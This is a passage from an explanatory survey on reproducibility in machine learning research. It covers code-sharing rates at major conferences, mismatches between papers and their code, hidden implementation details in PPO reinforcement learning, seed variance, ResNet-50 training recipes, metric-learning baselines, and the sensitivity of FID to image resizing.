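By this count, more than half of the 2025 papers had no code that a reader could run. Papers at the vision conferences include code slightly less often than those at ICLR and NeurIPS, but they include weights more often. About 60% of the vision papers with code also provide weights, compared with 43% at ICLR and 36% at ICML. This may be partly because the general conferences accept more papers on theory and optimization, which often have no trained model worth releasing.

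Neither of the two large surveys covers ACL or EMNLP, the main language conferences, but an older one does. In *Automatic Analysis of Available Source Code of Top Artificial Intelligence Conference Papers*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 36,679 papers published at ten conferences from 2010 to 2019 for links to the authors' code. The share with code grew from about 5% to 35% over the decade. Code was more common at language conferences than at vision conferences, and more than half of ACL papers had it from 2018 on. But these figures are at least seven years old, and much of language research has since moved to models that only a few companies can train.

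Hicsonmez and colleagues also break down code sharing by topic, which is closer to a comparison of subfields. They used a language model to assign each paper one of ten topics based on its first two pages. The topics include "reinforcement learning and decision making" and "large language models and foundation models", while vision papers could fall under several, such as 3D vision or image and video synthesis. The share of papers with code has fallen in most topics, with a few exceptions such as optimization and theory, where it has generally been stable or rising. They show these results in a chart, but their appendix gives counts by conference and not by topic, so it has no figure for reinforcement learning to compare with the conference counts. Papers that use reinforcement learning to train a language model, which are now common, also had to go under a single topic.

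### Did code sharing really fall in 2025?

The tables in Hicsonmez and colleagues' study only partly support its claim that code sharing declined markedly at all five conferences in 2025. The share of papers with training or test code dropped sharply only at ICCV. It fell by about one to two points at CVPR, ICLR and NeurIPS, and rose slightly at ICML, from 43.7% to 44.5%. Training code alone did become less common at all five.

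The NeurIPS figure may be wrong, however. For 2025, the appendix lists 1,927 papers with training code, 2,079 with test code and 2,608 with at least one of the two. That total is 25% larger than the test-code count, while in every other case the total is less than 9% larger than the higher of the two counts. If NeurIPS 2025 had followed that pattern, the total would be at most about 2,260 papers, or 43%, and the decline there would indeed be marked.

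Late releases could explain part of the fall. Authors often publish an empty repository, promise that the code is coming, and add it months later. Hicsonmez and colleagues collected their citation counts in January 2026. If they downloaded the repositories at about the same time, authors at NeurIPS 2025 had only weeks after the conference to release their code and ICCV authors about three months, much less than authors from earlier years. Sharing of training code fell most at these two conferences, by 11 percentage points at each. At ICCV, the share of downloaded repositories with neither training nor test code also rose, from 14% in 2023 to 24% in 2025, as would happen if many authors hadn't uploaded their code yet. Late releases can't explain the whole fall, because sharing at CVPR peaked in 2022.

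At NeurIPS, 684 papers contained no web link in 2023, compared with only two in 2024, probably because authors began to include the NeurIPS checklist, whose standard text contains links, in the published paper. By 2025 the model found a supposed code link in 96% of NeurIPS papers, but 2,067 of the downloads failed, up from 858 the year before. A failed download doesn't count as code, so wrong links cannot inflate the final figure. They could lower it, because the model chose one link per paper and may have picked a checklist link over the real repository. Repeating the count in late 2026 would show how much of the fall was real.

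### Why the counts disagree

For 2024, Coakley and colleagues found links to code in 69% of papers, while Hicsonmez and colleagues found actual code for 49% of papers at the three conferences that both studies cover. Hicsonmez and colleagues also cite an earlier figure of 20% for the same conferences, which was based only on abstracts.

Some of the gap between 69% and 49% comes from how the studies counted. Coakley's model overcounted slightly, and correcting for that lowers 69% to about 63%. Coakley and colleagues also left out theoretical papers, and excluding them from Hicsonmez's figure would raise it from 49% to roughly 52%. The remaining 11 points or so probably come mostly from links that were dead, led to empty repositories or went to the wrong place, though the two studies also cover slightly different conferences.

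The lower figure for code sharing, about 52% of papers, is the better one to use in the 64% estimate, because the 86% success rate comes from papers whose code Gundersen and colleagues had found. Using it lowers the estimate to roughly 56%.

Other counts are higher because they include code supplied without a link. Salunkhe and colleagues used an agent that also read the supplementary files uploaded with papers. They found code for 77% of the NeurIPS 2025 papers they could fully verify, compared with Hicsonmez's 49% for the same conference. Part of this difference may come from the 313 of 1,000 papers that the agent could not fully verify. If none of those had code, the 77% would fall to 53%.

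Reported rates of code sharing also depend on when they are measured and who is asked. At NeurIPS 2019, 39% of authors said at submission that their code was available, but 74% of the final papers linked to code, according to figures cited by Magnusson, Smith and Dodge in *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), a study of the checklist used at language conferences. Links are less reliable for data than for code. *Shoulders of Giants* (2024) checked the links in language papers that had promised to release something and found that most code links worked, but a considerable share of the promised data sets could not be found.

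None of these counts measures how well a subfield describes its experiments. Coakley and colleagues leave a breakdown by subfield to future work, and none of the surveys includes a conference devoted to reinforcement learning. A breakdown would also need different questions for different subfields. The seven items suit experiments with a fixed data set, but an author who trains an agent in a simulator may have no data to share and no split to describe. The items also don't cover the number of seeds or the version of the simulator. A thorough reinforcement learning paper could therefore score lower than a careless vision paper.

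### When the paper and the code disagree

A paper can document all seven items and still describe a different experiment from the one that produced its results. *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 real cases in which a paper and a code repository for it contradict each other in a way that matters. It excludes ordinary bugs, routine programming details and settings that a user can easily change. Of the 92 cases, 42 come from users' complaints on the code-hosting site GitHub and 50 from reports by people who had tried to reproduce a paper. The cases involve 72 papers, mostly in machine learning, vision and language.

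One paper describes a layer that multiplies a network's internal values by one learned number and adds another. Its code first passes both numbers through a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The layer in the code can therefore only shrink a value and add something between 0 and 1, while the layer in the paper can also enlarge the value or change its sign. A reader who followed the text exactly would build a different model without being able to tell.

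In 55% of the cases, the code differs from what the paper describes, as in this example. In others, the repository lacks a step that the paper describes. In the third type, the code contains an important step that the paper leaves out, which is the most obvious danger for anyone working from the paper alone. Such omissions make up half of the cases from reproduction reports but only about a tenth of those from GitHub, which suggests that people mostly notice them when they go through a paper systematically. About half of all cases concern the algorithm or the loss, the formula for the error that training is meant to reduce.

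These 92 cases can't show how common the problem is, because they include only discrepancies that someone noticed and reported. Some of the repositories were also not the authors' own. For 20 language and vision papers, Baumgärtner and Gurevych used language models to look for new discrepancies, confirmed them by hand, and added them to those already on record. The total was 129, more than six per paper, which suggests that many discrepancies go unnoticed, though the 20 papers were not a random sample.

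Released code doesn't always include everything the researchers did. Hicsonmez and colleagues write that in semantic segmentation, where a model labels every pixel of an image, some researchers improve their scores by combining several models or by averaging predictions over altered copies of each image. In the team's experience, such tricks sometimes appear in neither the paper nor the released code.

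A reader who fails to rebuild a result may therefore blame missing details when the details in the paper were wrong. Automatic checks do not yet catch these errors reliably. Of the 22 language models that Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested, the best two found 46.7% of the real discrepancies when given both the paper and the code, although stronger models have come out since. The models had most trouble with steps that the paper leaves out, because the text has nothing to compare with the code. A survey based only on papers, such as Coakley's, cannot find these discrepancies.

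## Why is reinforcement learning hard to reproduce from its papers?

None of the reproduction counts above gives a success rate for reinforcement learning. Researchers have instead taken a few well-known algorithms with public code and measured how much the scores change when they alter a detail that a paper might omit. Most of this work tests a family of algorithms called policy gradient methods on simulated robots. The most studied of these is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017. It is a good example because its central idea fits in one formula.

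### What the PPO formula leaves open

A PPO agent has two networks. The policy network takes in the current state, such as the joint angles of a simulated robot, and gives a probability to each possible action. The value network predicts how much reward will follow from that state. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps, the program updates both networks using those steps, and the cycle starts again with new data. The policy update maximizes the average, over the collected steps, of

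min( ρₜ × Âₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Âₜ ), where ρₜ = π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at step t and aₜ is the action the agent took. π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy network gives that action with its current weights θ, and π_old(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability it gave when the agent acted. Âₜ is the estimated advantage, which is how much better the action was than the average action in that state. The clip function limits the ratio ρₜ to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is often 0.2.

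Suppose an action had a probability of 0.10 and an advantage of 2. Raising the probability to 0.12 makes the ratio 1.2 and the formula's value 2.4. Raising it to 0.15 would give 3.0 without clipping, but the minimum stays at 2.4, so raising the probability past 0.12 doesn't increase the value. Clipping is meant to stop the policy from changing too much based on one batch of experience. An older algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), does this too, but takes more computation.

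A programmer working from this formula still has to decide how to estimate the advantages and whether to rescale them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 (advantage normalization). The value network needs its own loss, which OpenAI's code clips as well (value clipping). They also have to decide how to set the initial weights, whether to lower the learning rate during training, and whether to put the observations on a common scale. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) lists nine such additions in OpenAI's standard code that the PPO paper barely describes or omits.

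### What happens when the choices change

Engstrom and colleagues tested four of the nine additions. They trained agents with all 16 combinations on two simulated robots, Humanoid and the two-legged Walker2d, using five seeds and the best learning rate they found for each combination. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues trained over 250,000 agents on five robots to study more than 50 choices. When they varied every choice at once, the agents learned little or nothing, so they varied related choices together at random and kept the rest at good settings.

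| Choice | Engstrom and colleagues | Andrychowicz and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial weights | Needed for the best scores | Smaller weights in the policy's last layer raised Humanoid's score by 66% |
| Learning-rate decay | Needed for the best scores | Helped on four of five robots, by 15% on Ant and very little on the others |
| Value clipping | No clear benefit | Lowered scores |
| Observation scaling | Not tested separately | Crucial on every robot except Hopper |
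| Advantage normalization | Not tested | Little effect |
| Reward or value scaling | Reward scaling needed for the best scores | Value scaling crucial on two robots, harmful on Walker2d |

Some omissions are harmless, and leaving out value clipping could even help. A reader can't tell from the formula which omissions matter, and this sometimes depends on the robot. The initial weights are a particular problem because papers rarely mention them, as Andrychowicz and colleagues point out. They recommend making the weights in the policy's last layer 100 times smaller, so that the agent's first actions are close to zero whatever it observes. In reinforcement learning, the first actions determine the first training data, which may be why the initial weights matter so much.

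Engstrom and colleagues also compared PPO and TRPO with and without the additions. Each score in the table is an average over at least 80 agents.

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO with the additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with them | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

A reader working from the formula would build roughly PPO without the additions, which scores 15% to 17% below the full version. That would fail the 10% tolerance that Raff used as a last resort. Worse, the reader could draw the wrong conclusion about how PPO compares with TRPO. OpenAI's PPO code beats plain TRPO by 18% to 38% on these robots, but PPO without the additions clearly beats it only on Humanoid. On the other two robots, the 95% intervals overlap. A real reader's version might score even lower,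 because Engstrom and colleagues tuned the settings of every version they tested.

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* concludes that the code-level additions found in PPO implementations matter more than the choice between PPO and TRPO. Its results support this for Walker2d and Hopper. On Humanoid the algorithm seems to matter too, because TRPO with the additions beats the full PPO by 224 points. But that comparison is uneven, because the best combination of additions was chosen by search for TRPO, while PPO used OpenAI's standard combination.

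In one study, researchers removed the clipping from PPO, kept the most useful additions, and found "little difference" in reward. That fairly describes the results on Hopper and Humanoid, but on Walker2d the score fell by 13% and the intervals do not overlap.

The algorithm can work without clipping, its central idea, partly because the ratio ρₜ equals 1 for every action when an update begins, so the first step is the same with or without clipping. How far that step moves the policy depends on the learning rate and other details of the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights). In tests on Humanoid, the largest ratios regularly exceeded the limit that clipping should enforce. A reader who copies the formula exactly has therefore not reproduced what controls how fast the policy changes.

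### Which version of PPO?

*The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) gives the longest list of PPO's details, compiled by rebuilding the algorithm after studying OpenAI's code and its revision history. Thirteen details apply to every task, nine to Atari video games and nine to robots. The other six concern networks with memory and games where the agent makes several choices at once. The details were not tested one by one, so the list shows how much there is to copy but not how much each item matters.

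Many of the Atari details concern the game rather than the algorithm. The program repeats each action for four frames, shrinks the picture to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and reduces every reward to +1, 0 or −1. A reader could find these details in a 2015 paper on an earlier Atari agent. But the program also presses the fire button to start games that require it, and the blog's team found no paper that includes this step. The optimizer also uses a small constant, 0.00001, which is a thousand times larger than PyTorch's default. This value is not in the PPO paper or among the settings that a user of the code can change.

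OpenAI's code also changed over time. In the game Breakout, the PPO paper reports a score of 274.8, OpenAI's documentation for a later version gives 114.26, and the blog's team measured 409 with the final version. Some of the difference may come from how each group measured the score, but a reader would still have three official targets to choose from. The reported scores for three other PPO libraries are about 400, and at least two of those libraries were written to match the final version's details. The reported score for a fourth, RLlib, is 201, despite longer training.

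People can reproduce PPO quite closely once they have the details. The blog's team matched OpenAI's results on robots, Atari games and a strategy game, with three seeds for each task. But they worked from the code, and they still describe the job as far from trivial.

### The same algorithm in different codebases

Codebases for the same algorithm gave different results even before PPO. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) tested TRPO, PPO, DDPG and ACKTR on up to four simulated robots, usually averaging five runs. They compared three public implementations of TRPO, matching hyperparameters as far as possible. On the HalfCheetah robot, the original authors' code scored 1,939, the rllab library 834 and OpenAI's Baselines library 205. On Hopper, Baselines scored highest, at 2,828, and rllab lowest, at 1,303.

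The programs still differed in ways that Henderson and colleagues could not remove. For example, rllab used a simple linear function where the others had a value network. These differences limit what the experiment shows about small details, but a reader who knows only that a paper compared its method with "TRPO" also has to choose among programs that differ in these ways. If the paper used the Baselines code on HalfCheetah and the reader picks the original code, the reader's baseline will be about nine times stronger.

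Network size made an even bigger difference. With two layers of 64 units in the policy network, PPO scored 2,201 on HalfCheetah and 2,790 on Hopper. With layers of 400 and 300 units, a common choice for other algorithms, it scored −1,180 and 61. Henderson and colleagues changed one setting at a time, and they suggest a larger network might work with a different learning rate or clipping range. Authors usually report network size. The study's table of settings from earlier papers lists it for every algorithm, along with the activation function and batch size.

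The best algorithm also depended on the robot. DDPG had the highest average on HalfCheetah, where it scored 5,037 and TRPO scored 1,255, but the lowest on Hopper, where it scored 1,632 and TRPO scored 2,965. So checking a paper's ranking on a different robot doesn't really test the paper's result.

A reproduction can match a paper's score even though its agent behaves quite differently. In the Swimmer task, an agent can earn about 130 points by curling up and flailing without learning to swim. PPO averaged 107 there and DDPG 31, while TRPO averaged 214. Henderson and colleagues recommend publishing videos because someone comparing only the scores might miss such differences in behavior.

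### Why two groups of seeds can look like two algorithms

Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed, and divided the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves were so far apart that they seemed to come from different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0016).

This result is probably close to a worst case. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five. If the scores follow a bell curve, putting the five best in one group and the five worst in the other gives a p-value of around 0.003, so a typical split should show a much smaller difference. The experiment shows that five runs can mislead, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

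Averages over a few runs mislead more often when the runs fall into clusters. An agent that finds a good way of moving early on collects better data and improves further, while one that doesn't may stay stuck. Suppose half of all runs end near 3,000 points and half near 1,000. If two groups of five runs are compared, about a third of the time one group will have at least two more high-scoring runs than the other, which puts their averages at least 800 points apart. PPO's additions were worth 557 points on Walker2d. A reader whose rebuild scored 800 points too low would look for a missing detail, even though the random seeds alone might explain the gap.

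Publishing the random seeds doesn't ensure that others can reproduce the results. A newly written program may use its random numbers in a different order, so the same seed leads to different choices. Calculations on graphics processors can also vary slightly between runs even when the code and seed are the same.

Results vary much more between runs for some algorithms and tasks than for others. From five runs each, Henderson and colleagues estimated TRPO's average score on Hopper at between 2,854 and 3,076, but PPO's on HalfCheetah at between 1,920 and 4,165. They also found that most of seven influential papers had reported five runs or fewer. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) says that all seven used at most five, which is slightly wrong because the number for PPO was three to nine. Two of the seven reported only their best runs, so a reader who averages every run can't expect to match their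 results.

### Which published rankings changed

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how using few runs affects reported results on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which the agent gets only two to three hours of play per game. Most published results came from three or five runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues ran each of five algorithms 100 times per game, 13,000 runs in all, and repeatedly drew small samples from these runs to see what a researcher with fewer runs might have reported.

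Researchers usually summarized results on this benchmark by averaging each game's scores across runs, then taking the median over the 26 games. This median is so noisy that reliable comparisons need about 50 to 100 runs, and it is biased when there are few runs. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from the one with 100 runs by 0.03, on a scale where a typical human scores 1. SPR's advantage over another algorithm, DrQ, was 0.08.

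Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean instead. Ten runs on each of 26 games produce 260 scores. The interquartile mean drops the lowest 65 and the highest 65, then averages the middle 130. A few extreme games can't dominate it, as they can an ordinary mean, and it uses far more of the data than the median does.

They also recommend reporting an interval, which they calculate with a method called the bootstrap. For each game, a program draws ten runs at random from the ten available, allowing repeats, then computes the interquartile mean of the new set. It does this thousands of times and finds the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. With only three runs, the interval tends to be too narrow. The method needs the score of every run, so a reader can't apply it to a paper that prints only averages.

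With 100 runs, some of the published rankings no longer held. The reported medians put an algorithm called OTR ahead of one called DER, but DER may be better. DER also seems to be better than CURL, although the published scores showed the opposite. That discrepancy came mainly from a difference in evaluation rather than from noise. CURL was evaluated on its highest scores, whereas the usual method takes scores from the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER in CURL's way, it scored far above the published figure for CURL. The same difference accounts for much of the improvement that another algorithm, SUNRISE, had shown over DER. Agarwal and colleagues report further discrepancies on three other sets of tasks.

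These two problems need different remedies. The authors can explain in one sentence how they chose the score. Noise remains even if the paper is complete, and reducing it takes a lot of computing time. Five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games, under the standard rules, take over 1,000 days on one graphics processor.

### The simulator can change too

Simulators serve the purpose in reinforcement learning that data sets serve in vision, but they are programs that their developers update. MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind these robots, has gone through several versions, and so have the tasks that researchers built on it. Andrychowicz and colleagues note that the MuJoCo version can slightly change how some robots behave. They used tasks labelled v1 with MuJoCo 2.0, so a reader can't necessarily tell from a task's label which version of MuJoCo the researchers ran.

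Published scores give only a rough idea of how much the task version matters. In the ICLR Blog Track comparison, PPO on HalfCheetah scores about 1,750 in the original paper with v1 tasks, 2,149 with v2, and 5,819 in one library with v3. But another library scores about 3,000 with v3 despite training three times as long, so the version can't explain the whole difference. Separating the effect of the version from that of the code would require running one program with the same settings on each version.

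### How completely do authors report these choices now?

The most detailed recent count comes from an applied area, cybersecurity. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that used deep reinforcement learning for tasks such as defending a network or testing a website for weaknesses. Two reviewers read each paper and found complete hyperparameters in 21, partial ones in 24 and none in 21. Only 27 papers fully specified the environment, meaning what the agent observes, what it can do, how the system responds and what earns a reward. So at most 21 papers, about a third, gave both complete hyperparameters and a fully specified environment. Thirty-eight papers did not discuss repeated training runs, which show how much results vary by chance.

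Each paper had appeared at a highly ranked conference or journal, or had averaged more than ten citations a year. When the two reviewers disagreed and the evidence was unclear, they chose the verdict more favorable to the paper.

Cybersecurity papers may still be a poor guide to those at the main machine learning conferences. The field has few standard environments, so most teams build their own and have to describe them from scratch, whereas a typical robotics paper can name "HalfCheetah" and the reader can download it. The lack of standard environments could explain much of the missing information about environments, but not the missing hyperparameters or single runs. Those may reflect different habits, since mainstream work has normally used several runs for years, though often too few.

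McFadden and colleagues also tried to show that the description of the environment matters. They took an existing agent that looks for weaknesses in web pages and expanded its description of the current state from 47 numbers to 53, so that different kinds of attack no longer looked identical to it. Across 20 runs, the agent found 85% of known weaknesses, up from 75%. The intervals overlap a lot, so the improvement could be partly luck. Their test of PPO's hyperparameters is more convincing. Changing one setting, such as the learning rate, greatly changed the average score of 20 agents defending a simulated network.

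The cybersecurity figures aren't enough to describe reinforcement learning as a whole, but reporting is uneven in other areas too. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) gives interquartile means with bootstrap intervals, as Agarwal and colleagues recommend. But *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) found repeated training runs in only 10 of 42 papers that use reinforcement learning to train language models.

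### What a reader with only the paper can use

Reinforcement learning also has advantages for someone rebuilding a paper. The standard simulators are free, and each can produce as much training data as the reader has time for, so the reader doesn't have to request a private data set or rely on a possibly incomplete download. Many papers include pseudocode and a table of hyperparameters. For instance, the appendix to Engstrom and colleagues' paper lists 15 PPO settings for each robot.

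Such tables help most with the choices that authors think of as settings. They are less likely to include a constant buried in the code or a step that the authors unknowingly copied from an older program. Pseudocode can also leave the reader to work out the details, as a correct line such as "estimate advantages" does.

The blog's team also wrote short reference versions of PPO, each in a single file. The basic one has 322 lines and the Atari one has 339. They are much easier to check against a paper than a large library, which spreads the same details over many files. But anyone who uses them to rebuild PPO is no longer working from the paper alone, because the files are in effect copies of OpenAI's choices.

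Many papers modify PPO, though, and their readers can start from a public version of it, much as a vision researcher starts from PyTorch, and write only the new part from the text. This still counts as a rebuild because the new paper's own code stays closed. It works only if the paper identifies the version of PPO it modifies. One sentence naming the repository and the exact revision settles most of the 37 details.

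Readers can also use some of the blog's tests without reference code. The ratio ρₜ should equal 1 for every action at the start of an update, and if it doesn't, the program has a bug. On Breakout, a faithful version should score about 400. The most powerful test needs the original code, so someone who has only the paper can't use it. It involves running the new program and the original with the same seed and finding the first step at which they differ. The blog's team once found a bug in their own code this way.

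## Is computer vision easier to reproduce, and where does it fail?

Someone reproducing a vision paper can usually download much of the experiment. Everyone who uses ImageNet, the best-known benchmark for image classification, gets the same 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Libraries supply the common networks, many authors release trained weights, and shared code computes the scores. A vision paper can therefore leave out many details that readers can look up, such as the contents of ImageNet or the architecture of ResNet-50.

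There is little direct evidence on rebuilding vision papers, and it is less encouraging. In the study with the 40-hour limit, Gundersen and colleagues could not reproduce any of the four image or video papers that came without code. Four papers is a very small sample, so it is worth checking how far each of these advantages holds.

### One network, scores from 75% to 80%

ResNet-50 is a 50-layer image classifier from 2015 that researchers still use as a standard of comparison. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, found that papers reported accuracies from 75.2% to 79.5% for it on ImageNet. The papers used the same network but different training recipes. A recipe is everything about training except the network, such as the number of passes over the data, the loss, the optimizer, and the random crops and color changes made to the images. Wightman and colleagues then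 designed three new recipes (A1, A2 and A3), and the longest reached 80.4%.

| Recipe | Passes over the data | Batch size | Optimizer | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original ResNet | 90 | 256 | SGD | 75.3% |
| PyTorch | 90 | 256 | SGD | 76.1% |
| FixRes | 120 | 512 | SGD | 77.0% |
| DeiT | 300 | 1,024 | AdamW | 78.4% |
| FAMS | 400 | 1,024 | SGD | 79.5% |
| A3 | 100 | 2,048 | LAMB | 78.1% |
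| A2 | 300 | 2,048 | LAMB | 79.8% |
| A1 | 600 | 2,048 | LAMB | 80.4% |

These differences are large. A 152-layer ResNet scored 78.3% with an older recipe, so improving the recipe raised accuracy more than tripling the network's depth did. A reader who knows only that a result came from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet could easily miss it by several points.

As with PPO, some details matter much more than others. Lowering A2's learning rate from 0.005 to 0.002 reduced accuracy by 1.6 points, and going back to the usual loss reduced it by 0.7. Changing how much of each test image was kept when cropping made almost no difference. Vision recipes are at least easy to write down. Wightman and colleagues fit eight of them into one table, with about 30 settings each, and a reader with that table and the timm library would have most of what they need.

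Even then, the timm versions of some techniques do more than the papers that introduced them describe, so code written from those papers may not match timm's. These experiments also use PyTorch's version of ResNet-50, which reduces the image's resolution at a slightly different point from the 2015 original.

Changing the training recipe can also reverse a ranking, so two readers who each follow a different recipe exactly can disagree about which network is better. Wightman and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size, and tuned a recipe for each. ResNet-50 won by 79.9% to 79.6% when both networks used its recipe, and DeiT-S won by 80.4% to 79.2% when both used DeiT-S's.

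### Thirteen years of metric learning

Comparing new methods with poorly trained older ones can make a field seem to progress faster than it does. The best-documented case is metric learning, where papers changed several things at once. Metric learning models turn each image into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar images. One common score is the share of test images whose nearest neighbor belongs to the same class.

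Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, tested 14 methods from 2006 to 2019. Every method started from the same pretrained network and used the same image crops and batch size. The team tuned each one on held-out training classes and averaged ten runs. Many papers had reported more than twice the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006.

| Benchmark | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best newer method |
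| --- | --- | --- |
| CUB200 (birds) | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars196 (cars) | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Stanford Online Products | 73.1% | 76.2% |

Musgrave and colleagues describe the trend over the years as relatively flat. That is fair for the bird benchmark, where the 2006 method scored highest. On the other two benchmarks, the best newer methods lead by three to four points, which is well outside the 95% intervals but far short of a doubling.

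The published gains seem to have had several causes. Some of the low scores for old methods apparently came from a 2016 paper that used only a small part of the available image pairs and a poor setting for one of the losses. Later researchers copied its numbers instead of rerunning the old methods. Papers also started from different pretrained networks. On the bird images, one popular network scored 41% before any metric learning and another scored 51%. Most papers had no validation set. Researchers checked accuracy on the test set during training and reported the best value, so a reader who tests only once should not expect to match it.

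At least one omission would have directly hurt a reproduction. A 2019 paper didn't mention that its code froze certain layers of the pretrained network during training. According to a comment in the code, this added two points on the bird benchmark.

Even a reader who matched the new method's score exactly would have trouble checking the improvement these papers claim. They would also have to build the old method properly, and a paper usually describes its baselines in much less detail than its own method. Testing methods under equal conditions doesn't fully solve this either. Musgrave and colleagues used a batch size of 32, which put one method, FastAP, near the bottom on bird images. With a batch size of 256, it performed about as well as the rest.

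### How FID scores generated images

A classifier's accuracy is easy to compute, but there is no right answer to compare a generated image with. Most papers on image generation instead report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones. A program computes it as follows:

1. Resize all the images, real and generated, to 299 by 299 pixels.
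2. Run each image through Inception-v3, an older ImageNet classifier, and save the numbers from one of its last layers. These are the image's features.
3. For each set of images, compute the mean of the features (μ for real images, μ̂ for generated ones) and their covariance matrix (Σ and Σ̂), which records how the features vary together.
4. Put these into the formula

FID = ‖μ − μ̂‖² + Tr(Σ + Σ̂ − 2(ΣΣ̂)^½)

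Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real images had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones 6 and 1.5, the FID would be 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. A lower FID is better, and two identical sets have an FID of 0.

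*On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) showed that the seemingly harmless resizing in step 1 can affect FID. The more a program shrinks a photograph, the wider the area it should average over, or fine details such as hair turn into jagged noise. The image library PIL adjusts the area this way, but the resizing functions in the usual PyTorch and TensorFlow code for FID did not. Parmar and colleagues measured the effect on a set of face photographs and on faces generated by StyleGAN2.

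| Resizing function | Real photos against the same photos resized with PIL bicubic | Generated faces against real photos resized with PIL bicubic | Generated faces against real photos, both resized this way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIL bicubic | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| PIL bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |

Recent methods on this benchmark typically differed by less than 1 point, so the measured distance between two copies of the same photographs can exceed the gap between two competing generators' scores. The largest errors occur when one group publishes features for the real images and another group resizes its generated images differently. Processing both sets the same way makes the error much smaller, though even 0.23 points could change a close ranking.

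The file format of the images also affects FID. Saving the real photographs as JPEGs at PIL's default quality gave them an FID of about 21 against the uncompressed versions, although people can hardly see the difference. On a benchmark of church photographs that were already JPEGs, compressing the generated images improved StyleGAN2's score from 4.00 to 3.48, so someone could report a better score than StyleGAN2's without changing the model.

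Researchers can also change a fixed data set before training starts, often by shrinking the images to save computing time. When Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on face photographs shrunk with PyTorch's function, it scored 5.13, compared with 6.21 when they used PIL's better function. If a paper includes only the sentence "we resized the images to 256 by 256", readers have to choose the resizing function themselves.

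Unlike many of the hidden choices in reinforcement learning, this problem is easy to fix. Parmar and colleagues released a library, clean-fid, that standardizes the resizing, and a paper can name its evaluation code in one sentence, as some recent ones do. *Elucidating Representation Degradation Problem in Diffusion Model Training* (2026) names an earlier paper's evaluation protocol, uses that paper's file of reference images, and states that it generated 50,000 samples. *DiffMoE* (2025) warns that FID is sensitive to implementation details and re-scores some competitors' models under identical conditions, which is possible only when the competitors have released their weights.

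### Is a half-point gain just a lucky seed?

In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs, with 10,000 seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02% and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Picard also ran 50 seeds for each of three pretrained networks on ImageNet, where the best and worst runs differed by about half a percentage point. According to Picard, vision researchers widely consider a gain of that size on ImageNet significant, and sometimes enough for publication at a selective conference.

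The standard deviation is more useful than the range, which exaggerates the problem because an honest comparison wouldn't match the luckiest of 10,000 runs against the unluckiest. The standard deviation was 0.23 points on CIFAR-10 and about 0.10 on ImageNet. For the difference between two single runs, it is √2 times as large. If the scores follow a bell curve, two runs of the same CIFAR-10 model will differ by at least half a point about one time in eight. On ImageNet this should happen less than once in 2,000 comparisons.

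A false gain of half a point on ImageNet is more likely to come from differences in the recipe than from random seeds. An unlucky pair of seeds probably wouldn't produce a gain that large. Selection could contribute, as Picard also suspects, because researchers who repeatedly adjust a model and keep the best version are in effect trying out seeds. But picking the best of ten ImageNet runs should add only about 0.15 points.

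Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch with 100 seeds and also found a standard deviation of 0.10, with scores from 79.50% to 79.98%. This suggests that starting every run from the same pretrained weights did not make the ImageNet figures too low, which Picard thought it might have done. For ordinary image classification on a large benchmark, a reader who has the full recipe can expect to get within a few tenths of a point of the published score, which is much closer than most reinforcement learning papers allow.

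Image generation is less predictable. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained the same generator on ImageNet 25 times and generated ten sets of images from each trained model. The FID ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. Retraining moved the score 3.2 times as much as generating new images from the same model. The standard deviation between training runs stayed at roughly 1% to 2% of the score even with larger models and longer training. For the largest model, the luckiest seed scored as well after one million training steps as the unluckiest did after two million. Researchers who run each method only once could therefore mistake a difference between seeds for a method that trains twice as fast.

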